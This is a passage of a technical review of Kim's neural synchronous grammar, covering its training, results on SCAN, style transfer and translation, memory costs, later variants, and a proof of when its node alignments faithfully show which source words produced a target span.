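### Why the source trees have to be sampled

The parser is a grammar of the source language alone, with 20 nonterminals and 20 preterminals, and it gives each possible source tree a probability $p(s \mid x)$. Ideally, training would maximise

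$$\log p(y \mid x) = \log \sum_{s} \sum_{t} p(t \mid s)\, p(s \mid x)$$

With an ordinary synchronous grammar, a single table can handle both sums. Each entry pairs a source span with a target span, and the algorithm builds the two trees together. Kim's grammar doesn't allow this, because its trees need not match. Two separate target phrases can link to parts of the same source phrase, and then both must use the same tree for that phrase, so we can't compute their totals separately. The TreeLSTM is another obstacle because its vector for a phrase depends on how the tree divides the phrase, as well as on the words.

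Kim therefore maximises a quantity that can never exceed the true one:

$$\log p(y \mid x) \;\geq\; \sum_s p(s \mid x)\, \log p(y \mid s)$$

The right-hand side is an average over source trees, so training can estimate it by sampling a tree from the parser. The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms.

The bound favours a parser that settles on one good tree from the source sentence alone. Suppose the parser gives two source trees a probability of 0.5 each, and the correct target has a probability of 0.6 with the first tree and 0.01 with the second. The true log-probability is $\log 0.305 \approx -1.19$, but the bound is about $-2.56$. If the parser instead puts 0.99 on the first tree, the log-probability is about $-0.52$ and the bound about $-0.55$. Kim considers this preference reasonable, since researchers often assume that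 a sentence's parse doesn't depend on the task. It also helps with reading the alignments, which refer to the nodes of one particular source tree.

A training step for one sentence pair goes as follows:

1. The parser draws a random source tree $s'$ and also finds its most probable tree $\hat{s}$.
2. The inside algorithm computes $\log p(y \mid s')$ and $\log p(y \mid \hat{s})$.
3. Backpropagation through the inside algorithm adjusts the grammar's parameters to make $y$ more probable given $s'$.
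4. The parser's parameters move in the direction $\big(\log p(y \mid s') - \log p(y \mid \hat{s})\big)\,\nabla \log p(s' \mid x)$.

The last step raises the probability of the random tree if that tree accounts for the target better than the parser's most probable tree does, and lowers the probability if it does worse. Kim also trains the parser to predict the source sentences, and found this important. Training was still somewhat unstable, and Kim needed four to six runs from different random starting points to get a good model for SCAN and for translation.

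None of this guarantees sensible source trees. In discussing the family of grammars that includes Kim's parser, *Holographic Neural PCFG for Unsupervised Parsing* (Yamaki, Mochihashi and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that better prediction of sentences is only weakly correlated with better parsing as training goes on. One of Kim's translation models treated "as tall as" as a phrase, which linguists would not, and still translated the sentence correctly because it had learned an equally odd tree for the French. An alignment can therefore correctly record the derivation but refer to source spans that mean little to a reader.

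### Producing an output

To translate a new sentence, the model first takes the parser's most probable source tree. Finding the most probable target string is NP-hard even with the source tree fixed, because a string's probability is spread over many derivations. Kim therefore approximates it by sampling target trees from the grammar, rescoring the string of each, and returning the tree whose string has the lowest perplexity. Kim used 1,000 samples for style transfer and translation, but SCAN needed only 10.

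Each output thus comes with a tree, whose links are the alignments. But strings are rescored without regard to their trees, so the tree is simply the one sampled with the string. In the worked example, the second derivation accounts for 0.017 of the string's total probability of 0.634, so about one correct sample in 37 would present WALK JUMP as a unit. If the same string is sampled several times, one could instead report the most probable of the sampled derivations.

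### Accuracy on three tasks

Kim tested the grammar on four ways of splitting SCAN into training and test data. One split is random. In another, "jump" appears in training only as a command by itself. A third withholds the pattern "around right", and the fourth trains on outputs of up to 22 actions and tests on outputs of 24 to 48. Kim compared the grammar's accuracy (in per cent) with published results for other models, including T5, a Transformer that Google had pre-trained on a large amount of text:

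| Split | Kim's grammar | Recurrent network (Lake and Baroni) | Transformer | T5-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 96.9 | 99.7 | – | – |
| Jump | 96.8 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 99.5 |
| Around right | 98.7 | 2.5 | 53.3 | 33.2 |
| Length | 95.7 | 13.8 | 0.0 | 14.4 |

The grammar scores about three points lower than the recurrent network on the random split but much higher on the other three. Several other systems had reached 100% on all four SCAN splits, but Kim notes that many of them rely on knowledge specific to SCAN.

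Some of the remaining errors were easy to fix by hand. During decoding, Kim blocked the rules that turn "x after y" into two copies of "x", which raised accuracy by one or two points on every split. This is an advantage of explicit rules, since it's hard to imagine an equally simple repair to a Transformer's weights.

The second task was to rewrite sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* portion of a standard collection of parsed text. The baseline was a recurrent network with attention that could copy single words, while the grammar could also copy phrases. These are the BLEU-4 scores on a scale of 0 to 100 (Kim prints them as fractions, so 66.2 appears as 0.662):

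| Task | Examples | Baseline with copying | Grammar with copying | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active to passive | 2,808 | 59.8 | 66.2 | 79.5 |
| Emphasise an adjective | 696 | 11.9 | 31.6 | 66.1 |
| Emphasise a verb | 1,201 | 21.4 | 31.9 | 42.1 |

On the passive task, the two models scored about the same on BLEU-1, which counts matching single words (83.8 for the baseline and 83.6 for the grammar). The grammar's advantage came from matching longer sequences of words, so it chose about equally good words and put them in a better order. Without copying, the grammar's BLEU-4 fell sharply to 47.2. Kim warns that the outputs were often ungrammatical despite the good scores.

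Results were worse on translation. Kim used a small English–French dataset with 6,073 training pairs, including 1,000 copies of "i am daxy" and its translation. Kim measured BLEU on 583 ordinary sentences and accuracy on eight sentences that put "daxy" in new contexts.

| Model | BLEU | "Daxy" accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network with attention | 25.1 | 12.5% |
| Transformer | 30.4 | 100% |
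| Kim's grammar | 23.5 | 100% |
| Kim's grammar with contextual encoding | 26.8 | 75% |

The Transformer needed careful tuning on so little data, but it then scored higher than the grammar on BLEU and matched it on the test of new combinations, which was supposed to be the grammar's strength. Kim called the translation results "largely negative" and wrote that the Transformer had "thoroughly steamrolled" the grammar. Like the other models, the grammar mistranslated "i m not a cat", although sentences of the same form occur several times in the training data.

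In the last two rows of the table, contextual encoding gained 3.3 BLEU but lost two of the eight "daxy" sentences. Two sentences are weak evidence by themselves, but the same variant also did poorly on the SCAN splits that require new combinations. The style-transfer scores all come from models with contextual encoding. So the more accurate version of the grammar on natural language uses contextual encoding, which matters for interpretation because a source node's vector then contains information from outside its span.

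### What the sums cost

For a source of $S$ words and a target of $T$ words, the inside algorithm's running time grows with

$$|\mathcal{N}|\,(|\mathcal{N}| + |\mathcal{P}|)^2\, S^3\, T^3$$

where $|\mathcal{N}|$ and $|\mathcal{P}|$ are the numbers of nonterminals and preterminals. $T^3$ comes from the start, the end and the cut of each target span, and $S^3$ from the three source nodes in a splitting rule. Doubling the length of both sentences therefore multiplies the work by 64.

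Memory is an even tighter limit. The program stores a probability for every possible splitting rule and then blanks out the forbidden ones, so the restrictions on links save no space. With the 14 nonterminals and 14 preterminals that Kim used for translation, a 20-word source has about 650 million splitting rules. A 40-word source has 5.4 billion, which take up about 22 gigabytes at four bytes each before the program processes any target words. On realistic translation data, Kim ran out of memory on single sentence pairs even with the work divided among four 32-gigabyte GPUs.

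Kim suggests a "soft" grammar, whose symbols would draw on the source through attention instead of each linking to one node. Computation would then grow linearly with the source length instead of cubically. But this would remove the discrete links, which are the reason to prefer the grammar as an explanation.

Lou and Tu kept the links and made the rules cheaper. Both of their variants route each splitting rule through an extra label $R$ and sum over its possible values. The faster one uses

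$$p(A[\alpha] \to B[\beta]\,C[\gamma]) = \sum_R p(A[\alpha] \to R)\; p(R \to B[\beta])\; p(R \to C[\gamma])$$

This replaces one huge table of triples with three small tables of pairs. The three source nodes now sit in separate tables, though, which is why this variant cannot enforce the descendant restriction. The other variant keeps the source nodes together and separates only the target symbols:

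$$p(A[\alpha] \to B[\beta]\,C[\gamma]) = \sum_R p(A[\alpha] \to R)\; p(R, \alpha \to \beta, \gamma)\; p(R, \beta \to B)\; p(R, \gamma \to C)$$

When source and target have the same length $n$, the time grows with $n^6$ for Kim's grammar, $n^5$ for the variant that keeps the nodes together and $n^3$ for the one that separates them. Lou and Tu timed one pass over 1,000 pairs of random strings, without any restrictions on splits:

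| Length | Kim's grammar | Nodes together | Nodes separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 s, 1.4 GB | 31 s, 3.8 GB | 20 s, 1.6 GB |
| 20 | 341 s, 14.5 GB | 111 s, 8.3 GB | 40 s, 4.6 GB |
| 40 | out of memory | about 2,100 s, 16.8 GB | 83 s, 15.0 GB |

The comparison is less favorable to the variants than it looks, because they had 50 nonterminals and Kim's grammar had 8. Only the fastest variant handles 40 words comfortably, and that variant failed on SCAN. The variant that keeps the nodes together scored between 92% and 98% on the four SCAN splits, but these scores are the best of twenty runs.

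On translation, Lou and Tu's full grammar with the cap on links scored best, at 31.87 BLEU, while their variants that need less computation reached 30.5 at most. Kim had reported 26.8. Part of the gain over Kim probably came from longer training, since Lou and Tu's version scored 29.1 even with Kim's restriction on splits. Kim stopped training when perplexity stopped improving, but Lou and Tu noticed that BLEU kept rising long after that point.

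These scores are level with or slightly above the 30.4 of Kim's Transformer on the same data, so "steamrolled" now seems too strong for this one small dataset. However, Lou and Tu did not train their own Transformer, and they give no accuracy for "daxy".

Lou and Tu introduced the cap to correct heavily imbalanced alignments, but they don't report how often source nodes went unused. When a node is unused, a reader can't tell from the alignments whether the output still depends on it, as it does on "twice" in the worked example, or whether the model dropped that phrase from its translation. The cap also raised the time for one pass on 20-word strings from 341 seconds to about 4,700.

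### Later models with trees

No neural grammar with Kim's kind of node alignment seems to have appeared since Lou and Tu's in 2023, but researchers have continued to work on each of its parts. For parsers like the one Kim used for the source, Yamaki and colleagues describe methods that now handle thousands of nonterminals. Their own version uses 99.94% fewer parameters to score rules than the model it builds on. But these grammars parse one language and don't translate, so they solve only half of the memory problem.

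Another approach puts a strong network inside a grammar. Wang and colleagues use a grammar to reorder phrases and a Transformer to translate them. Summing over all the possibilities would have taken time proportional to the seventh power of the sentence length, but they reduced this to the third power by sampling the number of phrases and the trees. Their model improved on a plain Transformer when data were scarce, raising BLEU from 9.1 to 13.6 on Cherokee–English and from 25.7 to 29.0 on German–English with 1,000 training pairs. An older statistical system scored higher on Cherokee–English, at 14.5.

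Much of the improvement remained when Wang and colleagues used the grammar only in training and translated with the Transformer alone (11.2 on Cherokee–English and 26.8 on German–English), but this leaves no alignments to read. When the grammar is also used for translation, a user can force the translation of a given phrase, for example by requiring "from scratch" for the German idiom "von Grund auf". Wang and colleagues say that the method needs too much computation for large-scale translation and that the Transformer inside makes it less interpretable than a classic grammar.

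Shaw and colleagues combined their grammar with T5 more simply, using the grammar's answer when it produces one and T5's otherwise. *Compositional Generalization Across Distributional Shifts with Sparse Tree Operations* (Soulos, Conklin and colleagues, 2024) compared the grammar alone with Transformers trained from scratch. On a random split of questions about US geography, the grammar answered 76% correctly and the Transformer 88%. On translation between programming languages, the grammar had not finished after a week. Soulos and colleagues propose a model that manipulates trees as vectors. It scored 75% on SCAN's length split when they supplied parsed output trees, but only 6% with uninformative trees. At every step it takes a weighted mixture of several tree operations, so it has no discrete links, and whether its weights explain its output is much the same question as it is for attention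 weights.

Some recent translation models generate a tree only on the target side. *Top-down string-to-dependency Neural Machine Translation* (Kondo, Sudoh and Matsumoto, 2026) trains a decoder to write an English sentence together with its dependency tree. On Romanian–English it scored 34.17 BLEU, against 33.93 for a Transformer. The difference was larger on source sentences with seven verbs (35.94 against 34.95), but well under a point on most other sentence groups. The result is respectable, and the benchmark is a standard one far beyond the size at which Kim's grammar ran out of memory. But the decoder reads the source through attention, so its tree shows how the English words relate to each other but not which Romanian words they came from.

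The same is true of the syntactic language models that *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026) reviews. Many of them represent a tree as a sequence of actions and use specialised attention patterns that follow the tree. They model a single string, so they have no source to align to.

Large pre-trained models have taken over the tasks on which the grammar did well. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) reports that a version of GPT-3 scored 16.7% with an ordinary prompt and 99.7% with newer prompting methods on a SCAN split that requires new combinations. The successful method, from *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), has the model break a long command into shorter ones and solve them in order. "Look around right thrice", for example, becomes "look right", "look around right" and finally the whole command. According to *Compositional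 Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022), the prompt contains 14 worked examples, less than 0.1% of the training data that earlier approaches used. The intermediate steps resemble a derivation, but they are text that the model wrote, and it would take a separate test to show whether they reflect how it computed the answer.

On style transfer, Lindemann, Koller and Titov (2024), in *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations*, fine-tuned T5 on 100 active–passive pairs and got 73.7 BLEU. Extra pre-training on artificial rearrangements of parsed sentences raised this to 84.8. Kim's grammar had scored 66.2 with far more examples, though the test set-ups differ, so the BLEU figures aren't strictly comparable. T5 is the better choice for someone who only wants good passives, but these results are weak evidence about which architecture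 learns better from the same data, because T5 had already been trained on a great deal of English text.

### Why the grammar's derivation does not explain a Transformer

Even if Transformers are more accurate, using one for the output and the grammar for the explanation could misrepresent how the output was produced. Suppose both translate "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The grammar's derivation shows how the grammar produced the sentence, but the Transformer may have chosen the masculine form "noir" based on "chien", which it had already written. The grammar's rules don't depend on target words elsewhere in the sentence, so no derivation could show that dependence, however well its links matched a bilingual reader's.

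One could also fix the Transformer's output and use the grammar to find the most probable derivation of that string. This would give tidy links even for a badly wrong output. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a plain Transformer translated into Chinese a sentence about someone who "continued to hang out with the empty car he liked", and part of its output was about an unpleasant smell. That phrase exactly matched one in the training data, and Wang and colleagues think the shared word for "empty car" triggered it. Kim's grammar has to link every target word to some source node, so any derivation it found would connect the smell to something in the English sentence and would not include the training example.

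Even a model that is given the grammar may not follow the derivation. In *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) created pairs of artificial languages, gave language models the complete synchronous grammar in the prompt, and asked for translations. OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) was nearly perfect with the smallest grammars and shortest sentences, but its accuracy dropped sharply as the grammars grew towards several thousand rules. The models' typical mistakes were to pick the wrong word from the target language, invent a word or leave a source word untranslated. No derivation in the grammar pairs the source sentence with such an output, so the grammar could show that the translation was wrong but not how the model produced it.

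A derivation can explain an output only if the grammar produced that output. In the system of Shaw and colleagues, an answer comes with a derivation whenever the grammar produced it. Inputs the grammar cannot handle go to T5, whose answers come without one.

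## When a node alignment truly shows what produced a span

Kim describes node alignments as making generation "more interpretable than standard attention mechanisms". This claims both that the alignment identifies the part of the source a target span came from and that the model used that part to produce the span. Kim's evidence is the design of the grammar and a few printed derivations whose links look mostly sensible. Kim ran no faithfulness test, and sensible-looking links are evidence only that the alignments are plausible. Lou and Tu repeat that the grammar "excels in interpretability", but their experiments measure accuracy, speed and memory.

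No published experiment seems to compare node alignments directly with attention weights. The closest comparison comes from Kim's style-transfer experiments, in which both the grammar and the baseline sometimes wrote a placeholder instead of a rare word. Kim replaced each placeholder with a source word, using the word that the placeholder linked to for the grammar and the word with the largest attention weight for the baseline. With no other copying, the grammar scored 47.2 BLEU-4 on turning active sentences into passive ones, and the baseline scored 19.0. But the two models differ in almost every other respect, so we can't attribute the gap to better links. Even if we could, picking the right word to copy suggests that a link is useful, but the link still may not be faithful.

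The argument from design is stronger than the lack of tests might suggest, because a model's structure can rule out some influences without an experiment. The two-module classifiers that DeYoung and colleagues call faithful by construction are an example. For some versions of the grammar, we can prove which influences are ruled out.

### What the structure guarantees

The proof needs three conditions:

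1. The vector for a source node depends only on the words under that node and on how the tree divides them.
2. In every splitting rule, each child links to the parent's source node or to a descendant of it.
3. The softmax that gives a rule its probability runs only over permitted rules.

The inside probability $I(A[\alpha], v)$ is the total probability that the symbol $A[\alpha]$ generates the string $v$. It is the same quantity as in the previous section, but written with the string itself instead of its position. Under the three conditions, $I(A[\alpha], v)$ depends only on the symbol $A$, the part of the source tree from $\alpha$ downwards, and the model's trained parameters. The rest of the source and the surrounding target words do not affect it.

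The proof is by induction on the length of $v$. If $v$ is a single word, only a preterminal can generate it. The model computes the word's probability from the preterminal's vector, the vector for $\alpha$ and the learned vectors for target words. By the first condition, none of these depends on source words outside $\alpha$.

If $v$ is longer, $A[\alpha]$ must have split into two symbols, which wrote the two halves of $v$:

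$$I(A[\alpha], v) = \sum_{v = v_1 v_2}\;\sum_{B[\beta],\,C[\gamma]} p(A[\alpha] \to B[\beta]\,C[\gamma])\; I(B[\beta], v_1)\; I(C[\gamma], v_2)$$

By the second condition, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ lie at or below $\alpha$. The numerator of the rule's probability uses only the vectors for $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, and by the third condition the denominator uses only vectors for nodes at or below $\alpha$. The strings $v_1$ and $v_2$ are shorter than $v$, so by induction their probabilities depend only on what lies under $\beta$ and $\gamma$. The right-hand side therefore depends only on what lies under $\alpha$.

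Kim's main SCAN model and the translation model without contextual encoding both meet the first two conditions. Kim writes out the restricted softmax only for translation, where it runs over permitted rules alone. A program could instead compute the softmax over all source nodes and then set the forbidden rules to zero, in which case source words outside $\alpha$ would affect the denominator. This leak would be limited, because it would scale every permitted split of a given symbol by the same factor.

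The proof also excludes influence from the rest of the target, such as the influence "chien" has on "noir" in a standard decoder. Lou and Tu list this independence as a limitation of the grammar because it prevents the model from representing some complex distributions. But it also makes it possible to say where a span's content came from without examining the rest of the output.

### Changing "walk" to "run"

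In the worked derivation of WALK JUMP JUMP from "jump twice after walk", replacing "walk" with "run" while keeping the shape of the source tree can change the vectors for that word, for the phrase "after run" and for the root. The vectors for "jump", "twice" and "jump twice" do not change.

The rule that splits $N_1[\text{jump twice}]$ into two copies of $P[\text{jump}]$ therefore keeps its probability of 0.8, and the rule that writes JUMP keeps its probability of 0.95. So $N_1[\text{jump twice}]$ still generates JUMP JUMP with probability 0.722.

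The probability of the whole output can still change. Suppose the new root splits into $P[\text{run}]$ and $N_1[\text{jump twice}]$ with probability 0.7, compared with 0.9 for the old root's split, and $P[\text{run}]$ produces RUN with probability 0.9. The derivation of RUN JUMP JUMP then has probability $0.7 \times 0.9 \times 0.722 \approx 0.455$, compared with 0.617 for the original.

Other replacements affect different parts of the derivation:

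| Change to the source | $N_1$ over the first phrase generates JUMP JUMP | $P$ over the first word writes JUMP |
|---|---|---|
| "walk" to "run" | stays at 0.722 | stays at 0.95 |
| "after" to "and" | stays at 0.722 | stays at 0.95 |
| "twice" to "thrice" | can change | stays at 0.95 |
| "jump" to "look" | can change | can change |

The prediction that certain entries will stay the same is made in advance, as Madsen and colleagues require, and is unusually precise. It follows from the arithmetic, so running the test on a model that meets the three conditions would mostly check for bugs in the program.

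A node alignment guarantees only that source words outside the span a symbol links to can't have affected what that symbol generated. Words inside the span may or may not have had an effect. For example, when Kim's model linked half of an output to "after jump right twice", the word "after" may have contributed nothing to that half. Finding out which words in the span did matter requires another method, such as ablation within the span.

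### Where the guarantee fails or excludes little

**Contextual encodings.** If an LSTM reads the whole sentence before the TreeLSTM does, the vector for "jump" can depend on "walk", so the first condition fails. Kim concedes in a footnote that this "somewhat hinders the interpretability" of the alignments. "Somewhat" seems too mild to me, because the structure then rules out no source word as an influence. Words outside a span might still have little influence. One could measure it by replacing those words and recomputing the inside probability, but nobody seems to have published this.

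The problem affects all of Kim's style-transfer models, including the one that produced "a 2-for-1 stock split is declared by unifirst corp." The copied phrases in that output are an exception, because the copied node determines their words regardless of what the vectors contain. The model did not copy "by". That word links to "unifirst", but the model's choice of it could have depended on any word in the sentence. The French derivations that Kim prints come from the model without contextual encoding, so the guarantee applies to them.

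Running the LSTM separately on the words under each node should keep some context without losing the guarantee. A sentence of $n$ words would need $2n-1$ runs, most of them short. But the vector for a single word would still have no context, and context would help most with ambiguous words.

If children can link to any source node, words outside a span can affect it even when every link in the chosen derivation stays inside. Suppose the exponentials in the softmax for $N_1[\text{jump twice}]$ are 8 for the pair that produces two copies of "jump" and 2 for all other permitted pairs together, so the rule's probability is 8/10. Without restrictions, the denominator also includes pairs that involve "after", "walk" and the other outside nodes. If these pairs add 6, the probability falls to 8/16, and if replacing "walk" with "run" raises their total to 10, it falls to 8/20, even though the links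 for JUMP JUMP stay the same.

Enforcing the second condition lowered BLEU-4 by 2.7 to 5.2 points on the style-transfer tasks for Lou and Tu's variant that keeps the source nodes together, but did not lower it for their version of Kim's original grammar. Their softer alternative gives no reward to a derivation in which a child links outside its parent's node. This reward applies only during training, so it makes rules that allow such links unlikely but leaves them in the grammar, and the strict guarantee therefore no longer holds.

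We held the source tree fixed when we changed "walk" to "run", but the parser chooses that tree using the whole sentence. With "run" in the command, it might group "twice after run", and then no node would cover "jump twice". The alignment can't show this influence because it refers to the nodes of a tree that already exists. The words outside a phrase mostly affect whether the phrase becomes a node. Once the parser has made it a node with a particular label, the most probable tree inside it depends only on the words of that phrase, because the parser is also context-free.

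**The choices made higher up.** The inside probability covers how $N_1[\text{jump twice}]$ becomes JUMP JUMP, but not why that symbol appears in the derivation. The total probability of all derivations in which a particular symbol generates a particular target span is a product:

$$\text{inside probability} \times \text{outside probability}$$

The outside probability covers everything else in the derivation, from the start symbol down to the symbol in question, including the surrounding words. For JUMP JUMP it is $0.9 \times 0.95 = 0.855$, the probability of the root's split times the probability of writing WALK. Multiplying by the inside probability of 0.722 gives the same 0.617 as before. The guarantee holds only for the inside part. The outside part can depend on every source word, and it determines whether and where the phrase appears and which symbol generates it.

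The symbol matters because it can carry information down the tree. Kim's model translated "he is not daxy" as "il n est pas daxiste" and linked "n" to "is". It also correctly translated "he is daxy" as "il est daxiste". The vector for "is" is identical in the two sentences and contains nothing about "not", so the negation must have reached "n" through a rule further up the tree, at a node that covers "not". That rule selected symbols that could produce "n" under "is". This agrees with the guarantee, since "not" affected the choice of symbol and not what the symbol did afterwards. But someone who looked only at the link for "n" would conclude that it came from "is" and would miss "not", which a French speaker considers the most important word.

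The same would have to happen for "noir" if it linked only to "black". Its gender would come from a label, such as a preterminal that writes masculine adjectives, chosen at a node that also covers "dog". A full account of a target word therefore includes the rules on the path from the root to that word.

**Links to the root.** When a target span links to the root of the source tree, the guarantee doesn't rule out any source word as an influence on it, so we learn nothing from the link. The whole output always has such a link in these experiments. Smaller spans can have one too, because the SCAN restrictions let a child link to the same node as its parent. They even permit a derivation in which every phrase links to the root and only single words have narrower links. This derivation would meet all three conditions but give no information about where the phrases came from.

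### One string, several derivations

The guarantee depends on knowing which derivation to look at. For WALK JUMP JUMP, the second derivation, which links WALK JUMP to the root, accounts for only about 3% of the string's probability, so ignoring it makes little difference.

Attaching a probability to each link would be better than presenting one derivation. The probability that a symbol generated the span, given the output, is the product of the inside and outside probabilities divided by the probability of the string. For JUMP JUMP and "jump twice", this is $0.617 / 0.634 \approx 0.97$. The three word-level links have probability 1 because both derivations contain them. Lou and Tu's cap on links already uses a related quantity, the expected number of target nodes that link to each source node. Here that number is about 0.97 for "jump twice", 1.03 for the root, 1 for "walk" and 2 for "jump".

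Ambiguity can be much worse than this. When an action occurs three times, a derivation can group the first two repetitions, as in Kim's SCAN model, or the last two. A model that gave each grouping half the probability would produce the same output, but a single derivation from it would contain a phrase link no better supported than the alternative. Ambiguity is harmless when two symbols are interchangeable, because the string then has two derivations with the same links, and we can add their probabilities.

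Even a link probability of 0.97 applies only to the source tree that the parser picked. Another tree might have no node for "jump twice", and then the link couldn't exist.

Database researchers dealt with multiple derivations by keeping all of them. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, represent the provenance of a query result as a polynomial with a variable for each input record. Multiplication means the query used records together, and addition means there were alternative ways to reach the result.

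In one of their examples, a query on a table with records $p$, $r$ and $s$ produces one row with provenance $2r^2 + rs$ and another with $2s^2 + rs$. The query can derive the second row in three ways. Two use $s$ twice, and one uses $r$ and $s$ together. Why-provenance would list $r$ and $s$ for both rows, so it can't show which row would still be supported if $s$ turned out to be wrong. Setting the variable $s$ to zero in the full provenance shows that the first row keeps $2r^2$, so the remaining data support it, while the second row has no support left.

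For recursive queries, Green and colleagues define the provenance of a result by multiplying the records at the leaves of each derivation tree, then adding these products over all the trees. They also point out that, for context-free grammars, the whole-number coefficients in this sum count the derivations of a string. The inside algorithm computes the same kind of sum, with rule probabilities in place of records. Recursive queries can have infinitely many derivations when rules with a single item on the right-hand side form a loop. Kim's grammar avoids this because its only rule with a single symbol on the right is the start rule, which each derivation uses once.

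We can write a similar polynomial for the worked example. Let $R$, $T$, $W$ and $J$ stand for links to the root, "jump twice", "walk" and "jump", and weight each derivation by its probability:

$$0.617\,R\,T\,W J^2 + 0.017\,R^2 W J^2$$

Both terms contain $W$ and $J^2$, so every derivation in the example links to "walk" once and to "jump" twice. Setting $T$ to zero leaves 0.017, the probability of producing the output without the phrase link.

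The analogy is limited because a database query can use a record only through operations that the polynomial includes, whereas a rule in Kim's grammar uses vectors that already combine several words. The word "twice" has no variable of its own in this polynomial, although it is the reason there are two JUMPs. Setting $T$ to zero blocks a link but leaves the words "jump twice" in the command. Deleting those words would change the vectors and hence the probabilities of the remaining rules. Keeping every derivation resolves the ambiguity, but it doesn't show how the words under a node combined to produce its vector.

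### Blocking rules and adding a language model

Kim reports only one intervention on a trained grammar, a ban on splits that translated one half of a command twice. The ban raised SCAN accuracy slightly. The error was easy to locate in the derivations because both halves of the output linked to the same half of the command.

Kim's experiment is evidence for the "causal mechanism" half of the claim. Kim identified a step in the derivation as the source of an error and changed that step without changing the parameters, and the error became less common. Part of this result was inevitable, because a model can't use a removed rule. But the model often produced the correct output instead, which is more informative because it means the rest of the derivation was sound. The experiment tests the rules and not the spans they link to, so it can't show that the linked words contain the information the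 model relied on.

A similar experiment could also give a false negative. With ten nonterminals, two labels might both be able to make the same split. If the split were blocked under only one label, the model might make it under the other and produce the same output, even though it had originally used the blocked rule. Avoiding this would require blocking the split under every label.

Kim dropped the symbol that translates whole phrases with a language model because the grammar came to use it for everything. The probability of such a rule is

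$$p(A_{\text{LM}}[\alpha] \to v) = p_{\text{LM}}(v \mid \text{words under } \alpha)$$

This depends only on the words under $\alpha$, so the rule is compatible with the guarantee. If $\alpha$ is the root, however, an ordinary sequence-to-sequence model produces the whole output in one step, and the only link connects the whole input to the whole output. A grammar can therefore satisfy every formal condition for faithful alignments without showing which input words produced which parts of the output. Kim suggests penalising overuse of the language model in training. The phrase-based model from Wang and colleagues has the same limitation within each phrase.

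### When modules do not do what their names suggest

The best evidence on how far a model's structure can mislead comes from a different kind of tree-structured model. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) studies neural module networks, which answer a question by running a small program whose steps are trained networks. For example, to check whether all the dogs in a picture are black, the program should use one module to find the dogs, another to keep only the black ones, and others to count both groups and compare the counts. Ordinary training rewards only the right answer and doesn't force each module to do the job its name implies, so a program that looks like an explanation of the answer may not be an accurate one.

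For images, the researchers used NLVR2, a dataset in which the model judges whether a sentence correctly describes two images. They gave the model correct programs, so any failure would come from the modules rather than the choice of program. Experts marked the objects that each module should have selected in 536 examples. The faithfulness score was F1, which combines the share of a module's selections that were right with the share of the right objects that it selected. The highest possible score was 0.89 because the system's boxes around objects did not always match the experts' boxes.

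| Model | Accuracy (%) | Faithfulness (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| No modules | 71.7 | – |
| Flexible counting module | 71.2 | 0.11 |
| Counting by simple addition | 68.4 | 0.28 |
| Counting with few parameters | 69.6 | 0.28 |
| Few parameters, without outside context | 67.3 | 0.33 |
| Few parameters, modules pre-trained on labelled objects | 69.6 | 0.36 |
| Few parameters, both changes | 68.7 | 0.47 |

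The most accurate modular network was thus the least faithful. Its counting module had access to the objects' visual features, so it could do work meant for the modules below it. In one example, it counted three objects correctly even though the module that should have found them gave meaningless probabilities for most of the boxes. The simpler counting modules could use only the probabilities they received, so the modules below them had to do more of their own work.

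Context caused another failure, similar to the one in Kim's footnote. When the word vectors came from the whole sentence, the vector for "car" in "red car" could already encode "red". The module for finding cars might then find only red ones, leaving nothing for the next module to do. Another module, meant to find llamas, found none, apparently because the sentence also mentioned eating and no llama in the picture was eating. It found them once Subramanian and colleagues removed the rest of the sentence from its input. This change improved faithfulness, but on its own it lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. Kim's translation model also scored lower without contextual encoding.

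The text experiments used DROP, a dataset in which answering questions about a paragraph requires steps such as sorting and comparing numbers. On 215 annotated questions, Subramanian and colleagues measured how far each module's output was from the passages it should have selected, using a form of cross-entropy (lower is better). Training the modules on some of the intermediate steps lowered this score from 11.2 to 6.5, and answer quality rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7.

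They also tested a module that could skip the program and extract the answer directly, similar to Kim's language-model symbol. In models trained without correct programs, removing this module improved the faithfulness score from 9.5 to 6.9 (lower is better) but reduced answer quality from 63.5 to 60.8. The module had made models less faithful even on questions that didn't use it, because the steps it replaced received less training.

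The size of the failure on pictures depends on how one measures it. Averaging over individual uses of a module, instead of over examples, raises the score of the least faithful model from 0.11 to 0.39 and that of the most faithful from 0.47 to 0.55. Those two models rank in the same order under every method Subramanian and colleagues tried. A low score can also mean that a module performed its intended task poorly. The best model scored 0.71 at finding dogs but only 0.05 at finding safety pins, which are small and rare in the data.

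Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human labels is weaker here, because the explanation being tested is itself a human description of what each module does. If the module for finding dogs doesn't select the dogs, that description is wrong, whether the module does the task badly or the modules divide the work differently. But we can't determine from the scores which of these happened.

These results apply only partly to Kim's grammar. Its symbols have names like $N_1$ and no assigned functions that they could fail to perform. When the three conditions hold, the proof also establishes where a symbol's information can come from, a guarantee the module networks lacked. The warning still applies to any further meaning people give the symbols or links, such as "this symbol repeats the action" or "this link is a translation". It applies even more directly to the versions with contextual encoding,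 where words can influence spans that aren't linked to them.

A model's alignments still need checking when it performs well on new combinations. On NLVR2, Subramanian and colleagues found that their more faithful models did not generalise better, and the least faithful one tended to do best. On DROP, though, training the modules on intermediate steps raised performance on unfamiliar operations from 32.3 to 78.3. The high SCAN scores of Kim's grammar are therefore weak evidence by themselves about its alignments.

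A recent theoretical paper gives a general form of this distinction between where a part sits and what it does. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, warn that labels based only on a model's structure may not match the functions of its parts. They call an explanation compositionally faithful if one can use it to reconstruct what each part computes, to within a chosen tolerance:

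$$d(f, \hat{f}) \leq \epsilon \quad \text{for every part } f \text{ that the explanation covers}$$

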